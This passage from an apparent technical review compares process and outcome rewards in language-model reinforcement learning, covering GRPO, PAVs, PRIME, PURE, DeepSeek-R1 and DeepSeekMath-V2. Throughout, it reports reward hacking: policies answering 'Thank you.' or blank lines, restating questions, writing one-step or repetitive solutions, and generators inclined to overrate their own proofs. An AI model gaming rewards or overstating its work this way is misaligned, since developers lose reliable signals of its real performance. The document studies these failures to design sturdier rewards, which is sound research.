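*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO, the algorithm Math-Shepherd used, trains a second network to predict a solution's reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO needs no second network, because the model being trained generates a group of solutions to each problem and the algorithm compares each solution's reward with the group's average.

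In the outcome variant, a reward model gives each solution a single score, and every token of solution i receives the same credit:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

If four solutions score 1, 1, 0 and 0, normalising the scores gives every token in the first two +1 and every token in the others −1. In the process variant, a PRM scores each step, and the algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group in the same way. A token's credit is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. An error therefore lowers the credit of its own step and every earlier one, but not of the steps that follow.

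DeepSeek compared the variants on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using reward models trained on Math-Shepherd-style labels. The process variant did slightly better on both benchmarks. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), citing DeepSeek's paper, puts the improvement from automatic PRMs over ORMs at only 1–2% and says this raises serious doubts about the usefulness of automatic PRMs.

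DeepSeek also examined how reinforcement learning had changed its 7-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Training made the majority vote over several solutions more accurate but did not raise the chance that at least one of them was right. The team concluded that the model had come to give correct answers more consistently on problems it could already solve.

### Progress measured by another model

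Setlur and colleagues thought that earlier PRMs had rewarded the wrong quantity. Their process advantage verifiers (PAVs) predict a step's advantage, but for a second policy called the prover. The full reward for a step is

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a),

where π is the policy in training, μ is the prover and α is a weight. The first term is the training policy's chance of success after the step, and the second is the change the step makes to the prover's chance.

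Using the training policy's own advantages as step rewards would add no new information. Reinforcement learning on outcomes already credits each step, on average, with its effect on that policy's success, so the extra term would only make the same update larger. Advantages computed under a different policy can add information, provided that policy is neither too weak nor too strong.

Best-of-K provers show why a prover's strength matters. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Suppose a good step raises Q from 10% to 30%, an advantage of 0.20. With four attempts, the chance of success rises from 34% to 76%, an advantage of 0.42. With 32 attempts, it rises from 97% to almost 100%, an advantage of only about 0.03, so a prover that can succeed from almost anywhere can barely distinguish good steps from bad ones.

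A very strong prover can also lead to reward hacking. When the team used such a prover's values as rewards, instead of its advantages, the policy learned to restate the question without solving it. The prover could solve the problem as easily from a restatement as from the original question, so each restatement earned a high reward.

The main experiment trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Both had already learned from worked solutions and from their own correct answers. PAV rewards raised accuracy by a further 11 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger, in each case over 7 points more than outcome rewards did. The PAV-trained models also matched the accuracy of the outcome-trained ones with about a sixth as many training samples. The best prover for both was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. Both policies overtook this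 prover within a few updates, so the gain can't have come simply from imitating a better model.

Setlur and colleagues attribute this to exploration. Outcome rewards make every step of a failed solution less likely, while PAVs still reward the steps that made progress. After PAV training, the smaller policy was more likely to produce at least one correct solution for any number of attempts up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained policy did worse than the model did before reinforcement learning. This fits DeepSeek's finding that such training mostly makes a policy more consistent.

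PAVs reward a step for making a final answer easier to reach, whatever a human reader would think of the step. The paper explicitly rejects the view that process rewards should mainly measure whether steps are correct or relevant, because a policy may need to write "simpler, repetitive, and even incorrect steps" on the way to an answer.

### Step rewards from outcome labels

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presented PRIME, which obtains token-by-token rewards without labelling any steps. PRIME builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which trained reward models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each.

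The method uses two language models that start out the same. One stays fixed as a reference, and the other learns from outcome labels. The reward for a token is

r_t = β log [π_φ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where x is the problem, y_t is the token, y_<t is the text before it, π_φ is the trained model, π_ref is the reference and β sets the scale. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the reward is β log 2, or about 0.69β. If the trained model gives it only 0.1, the reward is about −1.10β.

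Training adjusts π_φ so that the total of the token rewards over a whole solution predicts whether the answer is right. The running total is then an estimate of value, and each token's reward is the change it makes to that estimate. This makes the model an ORM whose score can be divided into token rewards. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same log-ratio to an agent's actions, and notes that PRIME works only where the outcome is either success or failure.

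PRIME keeps updating its reward model on the policy's new solutions, which should make it harder for the policy to drift into text that the reward model wasn't trained on. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME also adds the outcome reward, comparing each solution's reward with the average for the others in its group.

Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME improved average results on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over a model trained only to imitate worked solutions. That baseline had no reinforcement learning, so the figure includes any gain that answer checks alone would have produced. Human judgements of steps may add little to this kind of reward, since also training on step-level data didn't improve the reward models in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*.

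### Why summing step rewards fails

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) investigated in *Stop Summation* why PRMs that are good at choosing solutions often fail as training rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on OpenAI's human labels and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The PRM scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly better than the Qwen team's PRM trained on the same labels, so it was not unusually inaccurate.

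The standard approach credits each reasoning step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. With this rule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training.

A solution from one of these runs shows what went wrong. Its first three steps are analysis of the problem, and the next six are an attempt to solve it that contains mistakes. The table gives the PRM's rewards and each step's credit under two rules, before the usual comparison with other solutions.

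| Step | PRM reward | Credit from summing | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

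The PRM's scores were sensible, with negative rewards for the wrong steps. But summing the rewards made the thinking steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely, including the two that the PRM scored well, so the policy learned to produce thinking steps without solving the problems.

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum of step rewards with their minimum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's reward, and later steps get nothing. (The experiments used a smooth approximation of this rule.) Inserting another thinking step worth 0.90 would raise the sum from 2.54 to 3.44 but leave the minimum at −0.70, so the policy can improve its score only by fixing or avoiding the worst step. The minimum also stays within the range of a single reward, whereas a sum can grow with the length of the solution.

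DeepSeek's process variant of GRPO also summed step rewards, and *DeepSeekMath* reports no such collapse. Normalising the rewards may have helped, because a step of average quality then adds nothing to the total. In its main run, DeepSeek also penalised the policy more heavily for moving away from its starting point, using a coefficient of 0.04, compared with 0.001 in PURE.

### One-step and empty solutions

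The minimum rule kept training stable for longer, but the policy could still exploit it by leaving out risky steps, because deleting a step can never lower a solution's minimum step reward. When training used only the PRM's rewards, reward hacking began at training step 270. The policy started answering with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, and the PRM's rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell.

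Cheng and colleagues attribute this failure to the PRM's architecture, which scores each step in order without access to what comes next. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, and the PRM cannot detect that the solution has ended there. They consider the failure inevitable when a PRM of this type is the only source of reward.

One-step solutions had a different cause. In one version of the algorithm, the team used the group's average reward per step as a baseline and subtracted it from each step's reward. If that average is 0.1, a two-step solution loses 0.2 and a ten-step solution loses 1.0, even if their total rewards are equal. The policy learned to put all its text into a single step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. The team avoided this by calculating the baseline per token.

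Checking answers against the key supplies information the PRM lacks, because an empty solution never matches. The team therefore gave a verifiable reward of 1 for each correct answer on a random tenth of the problems, about 800, and kept the PRM's rewards on the full set. The table shows the average score on the five benchmarks for each source of reward, using the best checkpoint from each run.

| Policy | Before training | Answer checks only | PRM only | PRM and 10% answer checks |
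|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Combining the two rewards gave the best results for all three models. The best-known result is Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average of 53.3 across five benchmarks, but its lead comes almost entirely from one of them. On AMC23, a set of competition questions, the model scored 82.5% with the combination and 60.0% with either reward alone. On the other four benchmarks, its averages with the combination and with each reward alone were all between 45.3 and 46.0. The other two models provide stronger evidence, because their gains of about 3.5 points over answer checks remain when AMC23 is left out.

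Answer checks don't prevent every failure. When the team doubled the weight of the process rewards, training collapsed at step 365 despite the checks. A few long, extremely repetitive solutions had earned rewards because they reached the right answer, and the policy learned to produce such repetition in only five updates. The team tried giving repetitive solutions a reward of 0, but the policy learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

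### Hacking a PRM trained without labels

In May 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues reran PURE's code with two new PRMs. Both used the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same PRM800K solutions, but the supervised PRM learned from the human step labels and the unsupervised one from the model's own probabilities. To get these probabilities, the researchers showed the model several solutions in a row, with a plus sign after each supposedly correct step and a minus sign after the supposed first error. They used the probabilities the model gave to these signs to measure how plausible the placement was, and trained the PRM to find plausible placements.

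The policies hacked the supervised PRM, and training collapsed in under 50 updates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding answer checks on 10% of the problems didn't prevent hacking in any of the three policies, and the smallest hacked the PRM sooner with the checks than without them. This weakens Cheng and colleagues' case that checking answers on a small share of problems is a general remedy. The learning rate was twice as high as in PURE's own PRM-only runs, which may explain part of the difference.

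Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training on the unsupervised PRM's rewards alone with no sign of reward hacking. Qwen2.5-7B did hack the unsupervised PRM, but later and more mildly than it hacked the supervised one. With the supervised PRM, it collapsed at around update 30 and produced blank lines, which earned a reward of about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, it began at around update 100 to write one correct step and stop. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that either 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3, and received a reward of 0.99 for this unfinished solution.

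To find the cause, the researchers trained another PRM with ordinary supervision on labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. Blank answers disappeared again, and the policy instead wrote its entire solution as one long step. The type of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the pattern of labels than on the training method, although the researchers don't yet know which feature of the labels matters.

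The unsupervised PRM scores well below PRMs trained on human labels at finding errors, averaging about 48 on ProcessBench. A developer therefore can't assume that the PRM that is best at finding errors is also the safest to train against. Other researchers in 2026 studied how to make PRMs more robust to noisy labels and to small changes in a solution's text.

### Rewarding an agent's actions

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) applied the method to ALFWorld instead of mathematics. ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent does household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, by issuing commands like "go to shelf 1". The agent has up to 30 actions per task. The process reward model (PRM) estimates success, so its training target for an action is the average result of all the recorded attempts that included that action.

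Choudhury alternated between training the PRM on the current policy's attempts and training the policy on the PRM's scores. Over three rounds, the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. These results show that the method works. Choudhury compared them with those of larger prompted models but not with those of the same model trained on outcomes alone, so it is unclear how much the step rewards contributed.

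Too much training within a round reduced the success rate. With a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the success rate peaked at 82% and then, after 400 updates, began to fall towards 70%, while the process reward on validation data kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect the problem by training several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge once the policy began to exploit one of them, but all the scores rose together. The only reliable warning was the success rate, which takes a lot of resources to measure for many real tasks.

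Two remedies helped. Retraining the PRM on the latest policy's attempts allowed progress to resume, though the third round added little. Choudhury also mixed in the advantages of a separate reference policy that succeeded 65% of the time, much as Setlur and colleagues had used a prover. In one run with 10,000 attempts and no reference policy, success dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. With those advantages included, it rose steadily to 82%.

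### What the gains cost

Most of these comparisons match the number of training updates or sampled solutions, not the total computation. Setlur and colleagues' sixfold saving, for example, includes only the samples used in reinforcement learning, not the many attempts sampled from many points in each solution to train the PAV.

PURE's PRM runs needed about 30% as many updates as its runs with answer checks to reach the same accuracy on the 500 MATH test problems. Each update used 512 solutions, so if a run with answer checks took 500 updates, the PRM would save about 180,000 solutions. Labeling the PRM's training data with continuations could easily have required generating more text than that. Eight continuations from each of 16 steps take about as much text as 64 full solutions, so the text saved would be enough to label roughly 2,800 solutions, and the Qwen team's copy of Math-Shepherd's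 data contains 440,000. Cheng and colleagues didn't need continuations because they used human labels that OpenAI had already paid for. A developer can also reuse a PRM across several runs, but Choudhury's results suggest that a PRM needs retraining as the policy changes.

The experiment with the unsupervised PRM comes closest to a fair test, because the PRM needed no labels and took only 5.5 hours to train on eight GPUs. Gadetsky and colleagues gave each policy the same problems and planned the same number of updates for every reward, with three runs each. Averaged over three benchmarks, the unsupervised PRM beat answer checks by 0.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The Qwen2.5-7B result uses the last checkpoint before the policy began hacking the reward, which a developer would have to identify in time.

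The largest of these gains may partly reflect a weak baseline. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with answer checks averaged 43.2 in their runs, but 46.0 on the same benchmarks in Cheng and colleagues' version, which reported the best checkpoint. The unsupervised PRM beats that higher score by only 1.3 points.

PRIME's advantage also looks modest in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Its published model averaged 48.9 on their five benchmarks, while two models trained from the same starting point using only answer checks scored 48.0 and 48.3. These models were trained on different problems, so the comparison is rough.

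*GRPO-VPS* (2026) tested process-supervised versions of GRPO on Qwen-Math models, averaging accuracy over four runs. Its own method raised the average scores of two models by 27.7 and 31.0 points over their starting levels, though these gains include the effect of reinforcement learning in general. It also beat another process-supervised method by 4.5 and 2.7 points, which shows that the design of the step reward matters.

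Small models trained with step rewards usually score one to four points higher than those trained with outcome rewards for the same number of updates, and about seven points higher in the most favourable experiment. It is unclear how much of this gain would remain if the outcome-trained model used the PRM's share of the compute for more training.

### Learning to judge steps from outcomes alone

If outcome training also teaches a model to recognise bad steps, developers have even less reason to train a separate PRM. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is PRM Necessary?* by prompting reasoning models to find errors in ProcessBench solutions. DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had tried PRMs and abandoned them, scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B scored 83.7, while Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3.

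Those models differ from that PRM in many ways besides their training, and they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In a second, more informative experiment, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on final answers alone and tracked both its accuracy and its ability to find errors. The two improved together, but on the two easier sets of problems error-finding improved faster, rising sharply in the first 80 updates. In 2022, the DeepMind team had similarly found that its ORM learned to recognise sound steps from outcome labels.

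In trained models, the ability to judge solutions remains linked to the ability to solve problems. QwQ-32B judged 83% of ProcessBench solutions correctly when it could solve the problem itself, and 72% when it couldn't. A model trained this way is therefore less reliable as a judge on problems it can't solve, which is where a human overseer would most need help.

Feng and colleagues also used the 72-billion-parameter PRM to choose among the reasoning models' solutions to competition problems, and it did no better than a majority vote. Letting each model score its own solutions worked slightly better. With 32 solutions per problem, QwQ-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, was 86.7% with majority voting and 90.0% with self-scoring, a difference of one problem out of 30.

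On harder problems, the models accepted far too many of their own wrong solutions. QwQ-32B solved one Chinese olympiad problem in 3 of 64 attempts. It accepted 55 of the 64 solutions, but only 2 of those were right, so a solution it accepted was slightly less likely to be correct than one picked at random from all 64.

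## What laboratories' training reports say

Nearly all the experiments with step rewards used small models, and many runs lasted only a few hundred updates. The main evidence on whether laboratories adopted the method for large models is the technical reports they publish when they release a model. These reports are good evidence of what a company did but much weaker evidence of what each choice contributed, because few developers repeat an expensive training run just to change the reward.

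Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that a paper presents the final idea and the experiments that support it, but omits failed attempts. A laboratory that tried PRMs and gave up on them would often not mention it, so a report that doesn't mention PRMs is poor evidence that the laboratory never tried them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish test results and safety assessments for their leading models, but little about the rewards they used in training. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google that write proofs in ordinary language reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) called Google's result an "existence proof" that language models can verify complex proofs, but they were inferring Google's method from its result.

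### Which models received feedback on their reasoning

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained PRMs to score individual steps and used them to remove faulty solutions from its fine-tuning data. For harder problems, the same models guided a tree search, in which a policy generates several next steps and the reward model's scores determine which to extend. A PRM's mistakes do limited damage in preparing training data, because a faulty solution that gets into the data is only one bad example among many.

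DeepSeek has described its rewards in some detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which covers its first major reasoning model, and in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which cover later general-purpose models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains how a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained two versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs.

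| Model | Date | Reward for steps or for quality of reasoning | Stage | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Scores for individual steps | Data filtering and search for new training solutions | To remove faulty reasoning from the training data |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | None for mathematics, code or logic | None | Reward hacking and the cost of retraining |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | November 2025 | A score for the whole proof | Reinforcement learning and selection | Right answers can hide bad reasoning, and many proofs have no answer to check |
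| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | None for the soundness of steps | None | None given |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | December 2025 | A score for the whole proof | Reinforcement learning | To improve proofs |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Rubric-based scores on tasks that are hard to check | Reinforcement learning | Robust scores from few human labels |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra proof specialists | September 2026 | A score for the whole proof | Data filtering, reinforcement learning and selection | To improve proof writing |

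Only Meta scored individual steps, and it did so while preparing data. None of the other companies describes rewarding a policy separately for each step during reinforcement learning. However, five of the seven models come from DeepSeek, and NVIDIA largely copied DeepSeek's reward for proofs, so the seven models do not reflect independent decisions.

### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

DeepSeek started from the base version of its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, and used GRPO to train a model called R1-Zero. It skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates worked examples, because the team suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model explored. The reward for a solution had two parts with equal weight:

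R = R_accuracy + R_format.

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek computed rewards with a program that compared the final answer with the key or ran the model's code against tests. The program also checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural reward model for these tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based", because it had found such models open to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the training process.

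R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The solutions also grew much longer, and the model began to check its own working and try other approaches. On one problem, an intermediate version squared both sides of an equation twice, wrote "Wait, wait", and re-examined its steps. The model learned these habits from rewards for its answers alone, which weakens the case for training on step rewards.

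The length of the run also matters. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 updates of 512 solutions each. In Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only run, with updates of the same size, reward hacking began at update 270. A PRM for R1-Zero would have had to resist reward hacking for almost 40 times as many updates, or DeepSeek would have had to keep retraining it.

DeepSeek first tried smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME problems and became repetitive as their solutions got longer. The team later had more success with Qwen's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. After about 10,000 updates on outcome rewards, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The value of answer checks evidently depends on the starting model. A weak model seldom reaches the right answer to a hard problem, so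 it may gain more from step feedback than a strong one. If so, experiments on small models make step rewards look more useful than they are to a large laboratory.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in several stages, beginning with a few thousand examples in a readable style and adding a reward for keeping to one language. Partway through, the team sampled new solutions for training and kept about 600,000 that had correct answers and did not mix languages or contain long paragraphs or blocks of code. These filters select for readability and right answers, so the face-mask solution would have passed despite its faulty "2 days in a day" step.

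DeepSeek used neural reward models for general requests, such as writing tasks. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to minimize interference with the reasoning. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and this model scored the chain of thought as well. R1 therefore received feedback on its reasoning text, in the broad sense that Korbak and colleagues use, but the feedback concerned harmful content rather than errors.

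### Three reasons against process reward models

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project and, unusually, described the failure. It gave three reasons.

Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. OpenAI's labellers worked on solutions with clearly separated lines, but R1-Zero's chains of thought can run to thousands of tokens and include false starts, checks and changes of plan. Labels that treat everything after the first error as wrong are especially unsuitable, because they would penalize a solution in which the model makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it, as R1-Zero had learned to do.

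The second reason is that it is hard to tell whether a step is correct. DeepSeek thought that automatic labels might not be good enough and that people could not label enough steps by hand. The Qwen team's results with continuation labels, published the same month, support the concern about automatic labels. Judging steps has since become less of a problem, at least in mathematics, because reasoning models have become good at it. R1 found errors in ProcessBench solutions better than Qwen's largest PRM did.

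DeepSeek's third objection is that a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining it takes extra resources. "Inevitably" is too strong, since Gadetsky and colleagues later trained two small models on a PRM's rewards with no sign of hacking, though in far shorter runs. The objection also applies to other learned reward models. DeepSeek ran into reward hacking with the models that judged R1's general responses, so it used their preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates. DeepSeek was in effect arguing for fixed rules over learned judges, whether they score steps or whole responses, and that argument doesn't help with tasks that no rule can check.

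DeepSeek concluded that process reward models (PRMs) are useful for choosing among solutions and guiding a search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning their advantages were limited compared with the extra computation they required. It gave no figures for the attempt, so it is unclear whether the PRM helped a little or not at all. The company also warned that its failure did not rule out the approach. The year before, it had found that step rewards did slightly better than outcome rewards on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The two findings can both be true if step rewards improve results, but not enough to justify the extra computation.

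### Making more tasks checkable

A laboratory that trusts rules more than judges can create more tasks that rules can check, as DeepSeek did on a large scale for V3.2. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the reward for reasoning and agent tasks came from rule-based checks of the outcome, with adjustments for length and language.

For programming tasks, DeepSeek collected bug reports and their fixes from GitHub, and an AI agent set up the software needed to run each project. DeepSeek kept a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass without breaking any others. The model being trained could then try to fix the bug, and the test results would determine its reward.

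For planning tasks, DeepSeek had an agent invent the problem, a solution and a program to check solutions. In one task, the policy has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, and the second day's meal budget depends on the price of the hotel. Such a plan is hard to find because there are so many combinations, but a short program can check a proposed plan immediately. DeepSeek produced 4,417 tasks of this general kind.

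The research organization Ought expected outcome-based training to fall short where results arrive late or can't be measured. Manufactured tasks extend this training to more problems without anyone judging individual steps. They don't remove the limit, because planning a trip under a fixed list of constraints has little in common with choosing a government policy whose effects take 30 years to appear.

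DeepSeek still needed judges for the remaining tasks. A conventional reward model outputs a single number and requires extensive human labelling. In V4, DeepSeek replaced it with a generative reward model that assesses a response against a written rubric. The policy also serves as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this design gives robust scores with only a small set of human annotations. Because one model does both jobs, the judge may miss the policy's mistakes.

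V4's final training stage brought back detailed feedback in a different form. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming. It then had a single student model write its own responses and trained the student to match the specialists' probabilities at every token. The training minimised

L(θ) = Σ w_i D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Ei),

where π_θ is the student, π_Ei is specialist i, w_i is that specialist's weight, and D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A simpler version, which earlier researchers used, gives each token a credit equal to the logarithm of the specialist's probability divided by the student's. This is close to the token rewards in PRIME. DeepSeek found that the simpler version often made training unstable, so it compared the probabilities of every possible next token.

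On-policy distillation gives finer-grained feedback than any process reward model and fits the literal definition of process supervision, but nobody judges whether each step is sound. The specialist models that serve as teachers were trained with outcome checks and rubrics, so distillation passes on whatever they learned from those rewards.

### Making the quality of a proof the reward

By late 2025, language models were getting almost perfect scores in math competitions that test only the final answer. According to Shao and colleagues, models trained to get the final answer right still often wrote invalid proofs, and often accepted obviously flawed proofs when asked to check them. Many proof problems also have no numerical answer to compare with a key. A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but the team wanted a model that could write and check proofs in ordinary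 language.

Shao and colleagues rewarded the quality of the reasoning, which put Ought's capability argument into practice. They presented their work as a way to build more capable mathematical AI and, eventually, to solve research-level problems.

The team first needed a verifier. It collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scored 0. Reinforcement learning then trained the verifier to list a proof's flaws and give it a score. If the verifier used the required format, its reward was

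R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the verifier's.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving the correct score for a false reason. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its fourth step divides by a quantity that might be zero. A verifier that gives the proof 0 but objects to the second step, which is correct, would still earn the full reward.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's work. Mathematicians scored the verifier's analyses on whether the reported flaws existed and justified the verdict, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those scores. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct verdict based on an invented flaw could earn nothing. After this training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verdicts stayed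 as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied those quality scores and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so some of the improvement could be reward hacking.

### What the reward encourages

The verifier could now train a proof generator (the policy). The team found that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws in it. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment as well as the proof:

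R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m.

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for its own proof, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the written self-assessment. A response in the wrong format gets no reward. The table shows the highest possible reward in five cases, all with a full score for the self-assessment (m = 1).

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | From the proof | From the self-assessment | Total |
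|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the generator assesses it honestly and 0 if the generator presents it as perfect. The generator can earn more by fixing the flaws it finds before it finishes. Proof quality counts for more than honesty, since a partly sound proof presented as perfect can earn up to twice as much as a worthless one assessed honestly.

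The formula doesn't reward the generator for expressing uncertainty. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless. If the meta-verifier accepts the assessment either way, the second term averages 0.144 for a self-score of 1, 0.12 for 0.5, and 0.096 for 0, so the generator earns the most on average by rating the proof as perfect.

"Honest" here also means agreeing with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a generator that correctly reports the flaw and scores its own proof 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while one that does not report the flaw can get 1.00.

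The verifier looks for individual errors, but Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO and gave each response a single reward rather than rewarding each step, so the credit assignment problem remains. In effect, they used an outcome reward and redefined the outcome as a sound argument. The verifier also reads only the finished proof, not the chain of thought that precedes it. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* made the same distinction with its lidar example. A model could learn to write excellent proofs while its chain of thought became harder to follow.

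### Labels without mathematicians

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and took people longer to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checks every analysis that reports a flaw. An analysis counts as valid if most of those checks confirm it. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given to the proof, that score becomes the label. If the checks confirm no reported flaw, the proof gets a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

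For example, six of eight analyses might accept a proof while two give it 0 for a missing case. If the rule requires two confirmed objections and the meta-verifier confirms both, the proof is labeled 0. The method assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

Extra computation can make up for a verifier that often misses flaws. If a single analysis catches a certain flaw 20% of the time, eight independent analyses will catch it at least twice in about half of cases, and 32 will do so in 99%. This works only if the misses are independent, because extra analyses don't help with a flaw that the verifier never detects.

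Mathematicians supplied the first scores, but in the last two rounds of training this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and they only checked samples. The team reports that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks. Human approval had become indirect, as it had with the model judges that grade steps.

### Results on competition proofs

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used the trained generator in a large search. The generator wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then revised the 64 best proofs using analyses that mostly pointed out flaws, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses or for up to 16 rounds.

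Mathematicians graded DeepSeekMath-V2's final proofs. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on another.

On the problems that DeepSeek's model solved completely, its proofs had passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified real flaws in its proofs. This is the best evidence that the model had learned to assess itself, because people graded the proofs, while DeepSeek's own verifier supplied the scores in some of the paper's other tests. But the results don't isolate the effect of rewarding self-assessment. That would require comparing the model with one that had the same training and search but not that reward, or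 with one trained only on final answers.

### Successors in 2026

DeepSeek soon reused the method, adding the proof problems and their reward to the training of V3.2-Speciale, an experimental model for long reasoning. It also used self-verification in one test with V4. The model wrote proofs in ordinary language and discarded those that failed its own checks, and an agent used the rest as guides for writing formal proofs in Lean. A program then decided whether to accept each formal proof, so an error in the model's self-checks could waste effort but couldn't get a false proof accepted.

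*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applies meta-verification to training a better judge. Training rewarded its verifier, based on a model with 35 billion parameters, for analyses that agreed with experts' findings. The verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. It scored 82.1 on a combined measure of precision and recall, well above GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. Requiring every check to pass catches more errors but also rejects more sound proofs. If each check had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, eight checks would reject about a third of them.

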